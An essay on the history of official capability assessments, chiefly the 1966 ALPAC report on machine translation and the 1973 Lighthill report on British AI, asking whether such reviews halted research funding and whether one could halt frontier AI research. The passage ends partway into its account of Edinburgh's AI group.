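# When official capability assessments have halted research funding, and whether it could happen to frontier AI

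## How an official review can decide research money

Governments fund much research whose uses are uncertain, and they sometimes ask for a judgement on whether the technology works well enough to keep funding. Several times since the 1960s, the judgement was unfavourable and funding then fell. The two best-known cases come from computing. In 1966 an American committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), saw no near prospect of useful machine translation (MT). In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), which funded most of the country's university science, published a survey of artificial intelligence by the mathematician James Lighthill, who dismissed much of the field's central programme.

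In the familiar version of AI's history, the ALPAC and Lighthill reports stopped AI research. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) says that the reports brought "major halts", that the US and British governments cut their support for AI in universities, that the US defence research agency DARPA began to demand timelines and deliverables, and that the slump lasted until the 1980s. ALPAC dealt with translation and Lighthill with AI research in Britain generally, so the paper is wrong to describe both reports as aimed mostly at artificial neural networks.

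Historians are less sure that the reports had so much effect. John Hutchins, the historian of machine translation, calls ALPAC's impact undeniable but warns against exaggerating it, and his *ALPAC* (1996) lists American projects that continued for years after the report. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), doubts that Lighthill set off any broad collapse. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the SRC steered Lighthill's apparently independent report at the outset, so the Council may already have partly made up its mind.

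The dispute matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. If a report can halt a field by itself, one hostile review would be enough to halt frontier AI research. But if reports have halted research only when other conditions were already met, the question is whether those conditions are met now, in December 2026.

### The term "AI winter"

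An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research. The phrase dates from a 1984 panel discussion at the American AI association's conference in Austin, later printed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In this scenario, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to move, and Japan's government drops its "fifth generation" computer project. Every start-up fails, Texas Instruments and the other big firms lose interest, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will pay for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it likely.

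That scenario doesn't include an official report. People first used the phrase "AI winter" during a boom, to describe a future they worried about, and writers later applied it to the 1970s. Haigh notes that describing 1974–80 as an earlier winter has become more common over time, and he blames online summaries more than scholarship.

The panellists also disagreed about whether disappointment leads to a loss of research funding. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought it would. He predicted that big companies would staff their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, the groups would produce little, and company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon could not see a clear connection between disappointment and the end of research funding. He argued that a customer who gets something helpful, though less than he hoped for, mostly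 ends up better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA had some experience that supported McDermott's view. At the Naval Electronic Systems Command he had looked at practically every development that involved computers, and all of them had been in trouble. The government kept buying such systems anyway, because there were enough successes among the failures.

Poor results do not stop funding by themselves. Someone has to decide to stop it, and an official assessment can help because the person who controls the budget can cite it as a dated, signed judgement.

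### What counts as an official assessment

An official capability assessment is a judgment of what a technology can do, made by or for a public body that has the power to act on the result. The result may be a *finding of weakness*, meaning that the technology does too little or costs too much to justify its support, or a *finding of danger*, meaning that it can do something harmful enough to justify stopping or restricting it.

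In ordinary grant review, reviewers compare proposals within a field, and money they refuse to one group often goes to another in the same field. In an official assessment, funding for the whole field, or for a whole line of work in it, is at stake. Early American AI went through little ordinary grant review. ARPA, as DARPA was called before the 1970s, supported well-connected laboratories without formal competition and without asking for specific deliverables, according to Haigh, so those laboratories had little practice in defending individual projects.

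The definition also excludes a company's test of its own product. The company may withdraw the product, but no public body has to act on the result. The result can still affect research funding indirectly, as in the chain of complaint Schank described, which runs from the corporate AI group to the Pentagon.

A critical book is the hardest case to separate from an official review, because it can also contain a very strong finding of weakness. The standard example is *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that learns to sort inputs into classes by adjusting numerical weights. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. The simplest version has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

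The limit that later accounts always mention concerns "exclusive or", a function whose value is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. No choice of weights will produce it:

- Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ > θ.
- Inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, which contradicts the line above.

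Minsky and Papert proved a limit on what a machine can do, which makes their result firmer than anything in ALPAC or Lighthill. Adding a second layer of units removes the limit, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train one. However, no funder had commissioned their work, and no agency had promised to act on what they found.

Neural network research still declined, and there are competing explanations. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against the networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Olazaran's article in *Social Studies of Science* traces the "official" reading of the episode, that researchers had to abandon the approach, to the rise of symbolic AI. Minsky belonged to this rival school, which had its own system for allocating resources. Yuxi Liu's essay *The perceptron controversy* emphasizes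 the technology instead. It argues that the networks hit technical limits to scaling and revived in the 1980s once backpropagation, a method for training several layers, removed those limits. In both accounts the research declined without an official assessment, which is a reason for caution about blaming an assessment for a decline that followed it.

### Four routes from a verdict to a halt

The longest route is through an advisory committee. The agencies that fund the research ask an outside panel to assess it, and after the panel reports, each agency decides for itself what to do. ALPAC was set up in 1964 by a joint group of three American sponsors of MT research, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency. In the letter that accompanied its report, ALPAC (1966) offered its findings as a basis for "useful changes in the support of research".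 It could only advise, because it had no control over the agencies' research budgets. A panel's verdict therefore affects funding only as far as the agencies accept it, and some of them may not.

A review affects funding more directly when a single funder commissions it, reads it and controls the grants, as the SRC did with Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence*. Lighthill presented his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion, which might help the SRC's Council members, also lay people, as they worked towards detailed policy and decisions. This arrangement also gives the funder ample opportunity to influence the result. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) links the steer Lighthill received to the SRC's concern about costs, but leaves open how far it influenced him.

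A go/no-go test is a scheduled test that decides, without a review, whether a project gets its next round of money. The sponsor writes the criterion for passing into the programme before the work begins. If the project fails, the default is to stop, and anyone who wants to continue has to justify it. A criterion that is too narrow lets a team pass with a system that can do nothing but the test, while one that is too ambitious counts useful work as failure. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State had something like the second problem in mind at the 1984 panel, when he described a nightmare in which a DARPA bureaucrat goes through the big AI projects and stamps "Failure" on each. His remedy was for researchers to say clearly what their systems could and could not do, and to stop pushing weak theories too far.

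The remaining way a review can stop research is by finding the technology dangerous, in which case the more it can do, the stronger the case for stopping it. A single convincing demonstration may be enough to show that a system can do something harmful, whereas the next team of engineers could always overturn a judgement that a technology cannot do something useful. A finding of danger is also a reason to restrict the work whoever is paying, while a finding of weakness only gives funders a reason to leave, and a company with paying customers can ignore it. A government can hold back its own grants at once, as the United States did in 2014 with some research on dangerous viruses, but it needs a legal power or the company's cooperation to stop privately funded work.

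### Three checks for cause

When a review appears and the money falls, three questions help to establish whether the review had much to do with it.

1. Did the money fall after the report, or before it?
2. Did the people who held the budget cite the report or use it?
3. Did money also fall where no report applied?

Dates are the easiest evidence to get, but they are easy to misread. Hutchins points out that some government-funded machine translation projects in the United States had already ended when ALPAC reported, so its report cannot explain those endings. But spending lags behind decisions because grants run for years, and officials often read a report well before the public does. Lighthill, for example, submitted his report in 1972, and the Science Research Council published it in 1973. The date that matters is when somebody decided to cut funding, and letters and minutes are better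 evidence of that than budget tables.

The same papers may show whether officials relied on the report. Even a clear citation is weaker evidence of that if the official who cites the report also ordered it. Agar writes of a preliminary steer from the SRC. Haigh goes further and argues that the purpose of Lighthill's commission was to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. Even if Haigh is right, the report may have affected the size and timing of the cut, since a funder that already wants to cut may hold off, or cut less, until a distinguished outsider has published reasons for it.

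The most demanding way to check whether a review caused a funding cut is to compare other places and periods. In 1973 the US Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, out of a Vietnam-era concern about military influence in universities. A fall in American AI funding in the following years may therefore have had a cause unrelated to Lighthill's report in Britain. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the "real" AI winter from the late 1980s collapse of a government-funded boom in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge in a narrow field, rather than from an official review.

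The choice of cases is also biased, and none of the three questions removes that bias. People remember ALPAC and Lighthill because funding fell. Reviews that changed nothing or recommended more spending are much less well known. For example, in 1982 Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported on British AI research, the same field Lighthill had reviewed, and, as Agar records, recommended a significant upgrading of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. A list of famous halts can therefore show what was present when they happened, but not how often an official assessment leads to one.

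### Conditions that make a halt possible

The number of funders is probably the most important institutional condition. Haigh argues that early AI was so exposed to the whims of government agencies because the work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades produced nothing with the clear commercial potential to attract other sponsors. ARPA was the primary funder of AI through the field's first two booms, as Garvey wrote in *Technology's Stories* in 2018. When one agency pays for most of a field, it can halt most of the funding by changing its mind. By 1984 AI already depended less on a single funder, and Drew McDermott's worst case required DARPA, the Japanese government, the start-ups and the large corporations all to give up within the same few years.

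Who appoints the assessor also matters. Specialists understand the work but have a career stake in it. An outsider without that stake may misjudge what is hard, and whoever picks the outsider can often guess roughly what that person will conclude.

The evidential conditions are what the assessor measures and what he compares it with. Hutchins explains that ALPAC recognised two possible grounds for supporting MT research, its intellectual interest and its practical promise, but judged it only on the second. It compared machine translation with human translation, and Washington had plenty of human translators. The same machine output might have been judged more favourably in a country with a backlog of documents and nobody to read them. ALPAC also arranged an experiment to compare human and machine translations, while Lighthill relied on the literature and on what researchers told him. A distinguished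 person's overall impression is easier to argue with than a measurement, which critics have to answer with a better measurement, but it is not necessarily easier to overturn.

Political conditions cover the rivals who want the money, the patrons who protect it and the general pressure on budgets. Ohlander's account of Navy procurement suggests that these can matter more than the quality of the evidence, since the Navy kept buying systems even when they ran late and over cost. He told the panel that DARPA would not have got Strategic Computing started without the enthusiastic endorsement of the agency's head, Dr. Cooper. But heads of agencies move on, and a successor who reads an unfavourable assessment has made no promise to support the programme.

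## Machine translation and the ALPAC report, 1954–1975

American machine translation won government funding partly through a public demonstration. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, planned the event with IBM. He went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic, then decided that the field needed a practical trial. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a very small system, with 250 dictionary items and six rules.

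The rules used number codes to choose between two English words or to reverse the order of two words. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the program check the word's ending for one of two further codes, 221 for "coal" or 222 for "angle". The ending *-a* in *ugla* carried 222, so the computer printed "angle". This worked on sentences the team had picked in advance, with a dictionary that gave at most two meanings for each entry, but it gave little idea of how many rules an ordinary scientific article would need. Dostert nevertheless forecast that within five years, perhaps three, machines might be translating texts in important fields in several languages. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that newspapers copied this forecast word for word from IBM's press release.

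The reference site History of Information credits such claims with encouraging governments to invest. The dates loosely fit that account. A Department of Defense official had already told the 1952 conference that he expected his department and other agencies to fund projects. The fullest record of their spending is an appendix to ALPAC's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966). It shows that the Navy funded research from 1953, before the demonstration. The National Science Foundation (NSF) made its first grant, $18,700 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in October 1954. Georgetown received its first $100,000 in June 1956, including $65,000 of Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) money passed through the NSF. The Air Force, which became the largest sponsor, began with $400,000 in fiscal 1956.

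These sponsors wanted to read Russian science, but few American scientists could read Russian. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown* (2016) describes machine translation as in part a response to a perceived crisis over the huge expansion of Soviet research. By 1960 the United States had 14 groups and about 150 people working on machine translation, at a cost of roughly $1.5 million a year, according to a survey summarised in the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science's *Machine Translation* (1975). The Soviet Union was spending about as much and had twice as many people working on it.

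### The sponsors ask for advice

By 1963 the joint group that coordinated spending for the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF wanted outside advice. That October Leland Haworth, the NSF's director, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to appoint a committee, which first met in April 1964. The review cost $59,000. The NSF paid $19,000, and the CIA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center paid $20,000 each.

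The three agencies paid for both the machine translation research and the ALPAC review. People often mistakenly name the National Research Council as the funder that gave up on machine translation, but it had no research programme in the field to cut. The Council is the Academy's advisory arm, and ALPAC was one of its committees.

The agencies that ALPAC advised already had doubts about machine translation. According to the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science, they had concluded by 1963 or 1964, with the NSF in the lead, that their investment had produced little of practical use and that the end was not in sight. The suspicion that sponsors shaped the findings is weaker for ALPAC than for Lighthill, since nobody has produced a letter in which a sponsor told the committee what to find.

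Its chairman was John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, a communications engineer who wrote an equally hostile letter about speech recognition in 1969. The other members were the psychologist John B. Carroll and the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard, David Hays of the RAND Corporation, Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and the linguist Charles Hockett of Cornell, who resigned in December 1964 and was replaced by Eric Hamp of Chicago. Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation and, according to Hutchins, had become disillusioned with it. Oettinger had written his doctoral thesis on a computerised Russian dictionary. So the panel understood the subject. Some members' careers were also moving towards computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers, which the panel went on to recommend for support.

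ALPAC made its most important decision early. It chose to judge machine translation only on its practical promise, because practical aims had motivated most of the spending. It then defined machine translation as turning source text into useful target text with no human translation or editing. Under that definition, any system whose output needed human correction had failed, however much work it saved. Every large American operation except one at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory relied on such correction, called postediting, so a good part of the verdict followed from the definition.

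### Whether anyone needed more translation

The main report spends more than half its length on human translators before it discusses machines. Federal agencies were spending about $13 million a year on translation. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The employment service in Washington had around 500 people registered for translation work and no requests for a full-time translator. In a sample from *Physics Abstracts*, 76 per cent of the papers were already in English, and several studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

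ALPAC also wrote to 45 information offices that had earlier complained of having too few translators. Of the 25 that replied, nine said clearly that a shortage had limited their work, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts, a budget problem that machine translation would not solve. The committee thought it decisive that it had found no intelligence organisation asking for more money for human translation.

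Government research managers disputed this after the report came out. James Titus, a journalist who covered Washington for a computing magazine, collected their complaints in March 1967. They said that skilled technical translators were, if anything, scarce, and that the Air Force had advertised nationwide for two translators and failed to fill either post. In *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, Titus himself objected that the list of 500 included freelancers who could not take full-time work, immigrants on visitors' visas, and bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical documents. These criticisms of the employment figures are fair, but they do less to weaken the finding about the Joint Publications Research Service, which had working translators to spare and published its prices.

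### Carroll's experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll designed one with the committee's money. He used six English translations, three human and three machine, of *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book on cybernetics. He drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. He then made six test sets, each containing every sentence once in a mixture of the six translations, so that no rater saw two translations of the same sentence.

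Eighteen of the raters were Harvard undergraduates with good backgrounds in science and no Russian. Another eighteen were English speakers who read scientific Russian well. They scored each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant perfectly clear, 5 meant that the general idea emerged only after considerable study, and 1 meant hopeless. To measure accuracy, Carroll then showed the original sentence to those who read Russian and a careful English version of it to the undergraduates. Both groups scored how much they learned from it that they had not learned from the translation, so a high score meant a bad translation.

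The undergraduates gave the human versions average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine versions 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Every machine version scored significantly below every human one. The accuracy scores and the time raters spent on each sentence put the six versions in almost exactly the same order. The raters who read Russian were slightly more generous and slower, perhaps because they kept trying to work out what the original had said, but their ratings separated the versions in the same way.

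This was much better evidence than one expert's impression, and its ranking is hard to doubt. Some machine sentences scored better than some human ones, and the two groups overlapped enough for Carroll to advise using large samples. Two features of the design probably made machine translation look somewhat worse than it would in use. The raters saw sentences one at a time and in shuffled order, so they could not use the rest of a paragraph to work out a garbled phrase. The English-only raters were also bright students with no special interest in the subject, while the real users were specialists who often knew roughly what a paper would say.

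In June 1965 a second study, closer to ordinary reading, by D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research compared how well people read the same Russian documents in three forms: human translation, raw machine output from the Air Force's system, and the same output after postediting. In physics, readers of the raw output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. In the earth sciences the figures were 16, 21 and 25 per cent. Postediting cut the loss of speed to 11 per cent in both fields. It reduced the loss of comprehension to 13 per cent in physics, but only to 23 per cent in the earth sciences.

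Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation work at MIT, agreed in testimony to ALPAC that the output served no useful purpose without postediting, and that with postediting the process was slow and probably uneconomical. He expected fully automatic translation to become feasible some day, but thought it needed basic knowledge that nobody yet had.

### The cost equation

Raw machine output was cheap to produce and slow to read, and ALPAC set out to find where the reading cost cancelled the saving. Its equation gives the saving S, in dollars per 1,000 Russian words, from using raw machine translation in place of human translation:

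S = CH − CM − W·N·(TM − TH)

- CH is the cost of human translation, $21.60. This is the Joint Publications Research Service's price of $16 per 1,000 English words, multiplied by 1.35 because English versions run longer than the Russian.
- CM is the cost of machine translation, $7.63, mostly for typing the Russian in and running the computer.
- W is the cost of a reader's time, $10 an hour.
- N is the number of readers.
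- TM and TH are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation, 0.16 and 0.08.

The machine saves $21.60 − $7.63 = $13.97 before readers' time is counted. Each reader then spends an extra 0.08 hours, which costs $0.80, so the saving falls to $0.37 with 17 readers and becomes a loss of $0.43 with 18. One agency told the committee that it normally prepared 175 copies of a translation, and that such documents made up about 90 per cent of its output. At 175 readers the equation gives a loss of $126.03 for every 1,000 words (ALPAC printed $127.03, an arithmetical slip). ALPAC also overstated the cost of a reader's time, using $60 a day when a salary of $12,000 over 220 working days comes to about $54.50. Correcting this moves the break-even point from 17 readers to 19, which is too small a change to matter.

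The reading time matters much more. ALPAC took from Carroll's experiment the finding that people needed twice as long to read raw machine output. But Carroll's raters had held stopwatches on themselves while they read *and rated* isolated sentences, which is a different task from reading an article. Orr and Small's readers were only 21 per cent slower, and ALPAC quoted that result without trying it in the equation. If TM is 21 per cent above TH, the calculation becomes:

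- TM = 0.08 × 1.21 = 0.0968 hours
- extra cost per reader = $10 × 0.0168 = $0.168
- break-even = 13.97 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 83 readers

If "21 percent slower" means that reading speed fell by 21 per cent, which raises reading time by about 27 per cent, the answer is about 66. ALPAC made neither calculation. With 175 readers, raw machine translation still loses money, but the loss falls from $126 to about $15 per 1,000 words. ALPAC's conclusion therefore still holds for a widely read document, though by a much smaller margin than its report implied.

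It also depends on each of the 175 copies having a reader. ALPAC doubted that people read everything they received, and recommended studying how they used translations to avoid producing ones that nobody read. For human translation to be cheaper, a tenth of the recipients would have to read the document using Carroll's figure for slower reading, or nearly half using Orr and Small's.

However, Orr and Small's readers lost little time but understood a good deal less, and the equation does not account for misunderstanding. A physicist who went back over the text until he understood it as well as a human translation would take more than 21 per cent longer. Users of the Georgetown system later estimated that machine output took them twice as long to read as original English, and human translation 32 per cent longer. Those figures put the break-even at about 26 readers. The equation also omits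 the value of getting a translation quickly, which was some users' main reason for wanting a machine.

### Postediting and the alternatives

Postediting improved the text but eliminated most of the savings. The biggest user of machine translation was the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, at Wright-Patterson base in Ohio, whose IBM Mark II system translated about 100,000 Russian words per working day. Consultants from Arthur D. Little found that the finished product cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the division's own translators and $33 for its contractors. The machine figure left out overheads and the cost of equipment, so the comparison favored machine translation. An average document took 109 days, mainly because it waited for editing and for figures and equations to be inserted.

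To put prices on the choices, ALPAC imagined an agency with 50 analysts who between them read 11 million words of Russian a year:

| Method | ALPAC's description of quality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Postedited machine translation | Fair | $400,000 |
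| Raw machine translation | Unsatisfactory | $80,000, plus readers' time |
| Human translation with machine aids | Excellent | $310,000 |

ALPAC tested postediting on 23 translators, who each translated one passage and corrected a machine's version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators produced 34 per cent less when postediting, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more. Eight found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier, and six saw no difference. Hutchins objects that ALPAC ignored this inconclusive result in the body of its report and quoted at length a physicist who had found postediting a waste of time.

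ALPAC asked six science editors and the owner of a translation agency to rank ten translated documents by quality, five from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Air Force. The Service's documents ranked higher. But each document was a translation of a different article, and one of the Air Force's five was an unedited human draft, which came last. Carroll's own test on the summed rankings could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. The main text reported only that the judges had found the Service's translations better.

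The row marked "Excellent" rests on the least evidence. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in the order in which they appeared. In an experiment with four translators, those without the glossary took on average 66 per cent longer, and those who used it made a third fewer errors. ALPAC did not assess the results on Carroll's scales, and it admitted that it did not know what the system cost. It was right that glossaries and term banks would be useful, but it accepted a small, promising trial as evidence for this technology, which it favoured, after demanding a full economic case for machine translation.

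### Other objections

The Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science describes further complaints from machine translation's defenders, chiefly Zbigniew Pankowicz, who ran the Air Force's programme at Rome. He accused the committee of using obsolete figures, hiding data that favoured machines and leaving out dissenting statements by experts. Pankowicz was defending his own budget, but some evidence supports his point about old data. The newest Air Force translations that ALPAC examined dated from November 1964, two years before the report came out, and managers told Titus that the system had improved continually since.

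Georgetown's researchers were angry that the committee had condemned their system without talking to them. None of the 17 listed witnesses came from the university. One was Paul Garvin, the linguist behind the 1954 demonstration, but by then he worked for the Bunker-Ramo Corporation. He told ALPAC that he would not advise his company to open a machine translation service.

The committee also printed samples from four systems, all translating the same Russian article about space biology. In one, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". The committee set these samples beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw. The 1954 team had built its system around a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems were translating an article they had not been prepared for. Two of the four were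 still experimental prototypes, which ALPAC did not mention. The comparison was a useful warning that the 1954 demonstration was little guide to how well machines could translate general text, but it could not show that ten years of research had made translation worse.

Hutchins's broader criticism is that ALPAC considered only what American officials and scientists needed, which was translation from Russian into English. A company selling machinery in six countries, or a government with two official languages, has different needs. He nevertheless accepts ALPAC's central judgement that the output was poor and did not appear to justify the money. Soviet researchers agreed that machine translation had not yet worked in practice, but concluded that the field needed more research.

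### What ALPAC recommended

ALPAC thought it wise to continue machine translation research for the sake of science, though it saw no reason to expect a practical payoff, and it did not write that the government should stop funding the work. It recommended funding computational linguistics, to be judged by its scientific worth and not by any contribution to translation. It also recommended funding improvements to translation in general, through faster human work, better measures of quality, shorter production delays and comparisons of machine aids. Neither recommendation covered projects whose purpose was fully automatic translation.

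In July 1966, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, wrote that some at the Academy feared the report, read in isolation, might end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. The Academy had therefore asked Pierce what computational linguistics needed, and it printed Brooks's letter and Pierce's answer at the front of the report. Pierce argued that small experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive". He wanted four or five centres at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, a total of $2.5 to $3 million a year, preferably from the NSF, whose grants for machine translation and related linguistics had come to about $1.5 million in 1964.

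It is unclear whether the NSF ever paid the full amount. The agency moved computational linguistics to its Division of Social Sciences, where Murray Aborn expected the publicity to bring in new proposals. It also renewed a linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania for two years. Titus doubted the country had enough computational linguists to staff four or five large centres.

The Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science infers from this that the committee had given up on machine translation and was trying to preserve government funding for linguistics. Pierce's request and some members' interests fit that reading, but it is still a guess about motive. Carroll's ratings and Yngve's letter would have troubled even a panel with no stake in linguistics.

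### How much the report changed

ALPAC's best-known figure is the $20 million it said the government had spent on machine translation and closely related subjects in ten years. Its appendix adds up to $19.8 million. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million. He points out that the total includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself, three conferences, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1.36 million for linguistic work at Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not regard as directly related. Those items come to less than $1.6 million, so most of his correction depends on his estimate that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on developing computer equipment. That estimate is less certain because the appendix does not say who received the Air Force's money.

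The same appendix shows how much the sponsors were spending before the report. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars. The Air Force figures are for fiscal years, and the NSF figures are sums of individual grants.

| Year | Air Force | NSF | CIA, direct grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.25, for work to March 1963 |
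| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 | none |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 | none |
| 1965 | 0.68 | 0.54, to mid-June | none |

By early 1967, observers in Washington were saying that the sponsors had been losing faith and cutting funding for four or five years. That is true of the CIA, whose last direct grant to Georgetown ran out more than a year before ALPAC met. It is partly true of the Air Force, whose spending fell by more than half between 1959 and 1962. Its spending jumped in 1964, when the Mark II service opened in Ohio, but the increase may reflect operating costs more than research. It is not true of the NSF, whose grants rose every year from 1960 to 1964. The NSF's figure for 1965 is low, but it covers less than half the year, and in earlier years the agency had made many of its grants in the last days of June.

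Some of the growth in NSF funding was no longer for translation. By the mid-1960s the groups at MIT and Harvard had turned to basic studies of language and saw machine translation as a distant goal. Hutchins dates the end of Harvard's machine translation project to 1964, yet the NSF gave Harvard $240,500 that June. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown had no funding after 1963. In several places, researchers had already moved from translation to linguistics before the ALPAC report recommended it.

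The NSF is the clearest case of a budget holder using ALPAC's findings. By March 1967 its Office of Science Information Service had dropped all direct support for machine translation. It had taken on improving existing translation practice, with machine aids where they proved practical, which is very close to ALPAC's own recommendations. The change began before the report was published. Pierce submitted the report in August 1965, the Academy's policy committee reviewed it in March 1966, and it came out that November. When Titus wrote in March 1967, Aborn had been going through the NSF's projects with their directors for eight months, so he must have started around July 1966.

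ALPAC's effect was weaker or harder to see elsewhere in Washington. The CIA said nothing in public, though people believed it agreed with the committee. The Army reported little effect. The Navy was looking for cuts, but Congress was pressing it to reduce all its research, and Titus thought ALPAC might not affect its decision. The Air Force had hardly changed its programme and was still funding work at Bunker-Ramo, IBM, RAND, Informatics and the University of Texas. Its officials did complain of a "climate of opinion" that made it harder to justify machine translation to their superiors.

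That climate may have done more damage over time than any immediate cut. The researchers' professional association dropped "machine translation" from its name in 1968 and closed its journal two years later. Wayne State University's project lasted until 1972 and the one at Texas until 1975. By then, according to the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science, the Air Force was the only part of the American government still funding the research. Hutchins estimates that there was no substantial funding for about twenty years, until defence money returned. ALPAC does not fully explain the length of that gap, because other pressures were at work in the same period, including a general turn in Washington against basic research.

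Comparison with other funders gives a mixed answer. American companies had already lost much of their enthusiasm without any official verdict. Itek had opened a translation centre in New York and closed it within months, and IBM had cut its staff and moved them towards more academic work. Foreign governments read the report and mostly carried on. Press releases about it delayed at least one European contract by a month, and some governments re-examined their programmes, but research continued in France, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union, among others. Funders in those countries had different translation needs, and no committee of their own had advised them to stop, though the technology there was no better.

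### The systems that stayed in use

Raw machine translation had a small group of satisfied users even when its reputation was at its lowest. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Euratom research centre at Ispra in Italy both installed the Georgetown system in 1963–64 and used its output unedited. Bozena Dostert, Léon Dostert's wife, later surveyed the scientists who used it, and 92.4 per cent called the quality acceptable or good. These scientists had chosen to use the service and paid nothing for it, so the figure is weak evidence of what readers in general would think. But Oak Ridge translated articles on request for its own scientists, and if only a handful of people read each one, ALPAC's equation favours machine translation.

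In 1970 the Air Force replaced the Mark II with SYSTRAN, a system by Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962 to start his own company. One of the four samples that ALPAC had printed as evidence of failure came from that company, and Hutchins believes a direct forerunner of SYSTRAN produced it. Pankowicz's office at Rome had begun paying for improvements to SYSTRAN in 1967, within about a year of the report.

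SYSTRAN was more efficient than the Mark II, but people still edited its output, so it did not give the Air Force machine translation in ALPAC's strict sense. In a 1972 study of its costs, postediting accounted for 37 per cent of the total and assembling the pages for 38 per cent. In the Mark II's first year, the shares were 31 and 40 per cent.

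## The Lighthill report and British AI, 1971–1983

University research on AI in Britain depended mainly on the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded it through its Engineering Board as part of computer science. A group that lost the SRC's support had few other places to apply, whereas American machine translation had three sponsors, one of which kept funding it after the ALPAC report. The psychologist Richard Gregory found another funder in 1970, when the Medical Research Council paid for his Brain and Perception Laboratory in Bristol, but a medical funder was unlikely to support work on robots.

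### Edinburgh's quarrels and the American computer

Gregory had left Edinburgh, one of the country's two main centres for AI (the other was Sussex). Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, had started the Edinburgh group in a flat in 1963. Three years later it became a university department, with a large SRC grant that Michie held jointly with Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind. Howe (2007) writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the three disagreed about what AI was for. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models of human thought. Members of the department also competed for computer time and, after Gregory left, argued over who should take over his administrative work. The university split the department into separate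 units under a steering committee, but the quarrels continued. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, describes hostility from colleagues in other departments with heavy teaching loads towards a group that did mostly research and got a surfeit of publicity.

Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American hardware. Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10 from the Digital Equipment Corporation because most American AI researchers used one and British groups could not run American programs without it. Michie himself called it embarrassing that Britain would have to import the machine.

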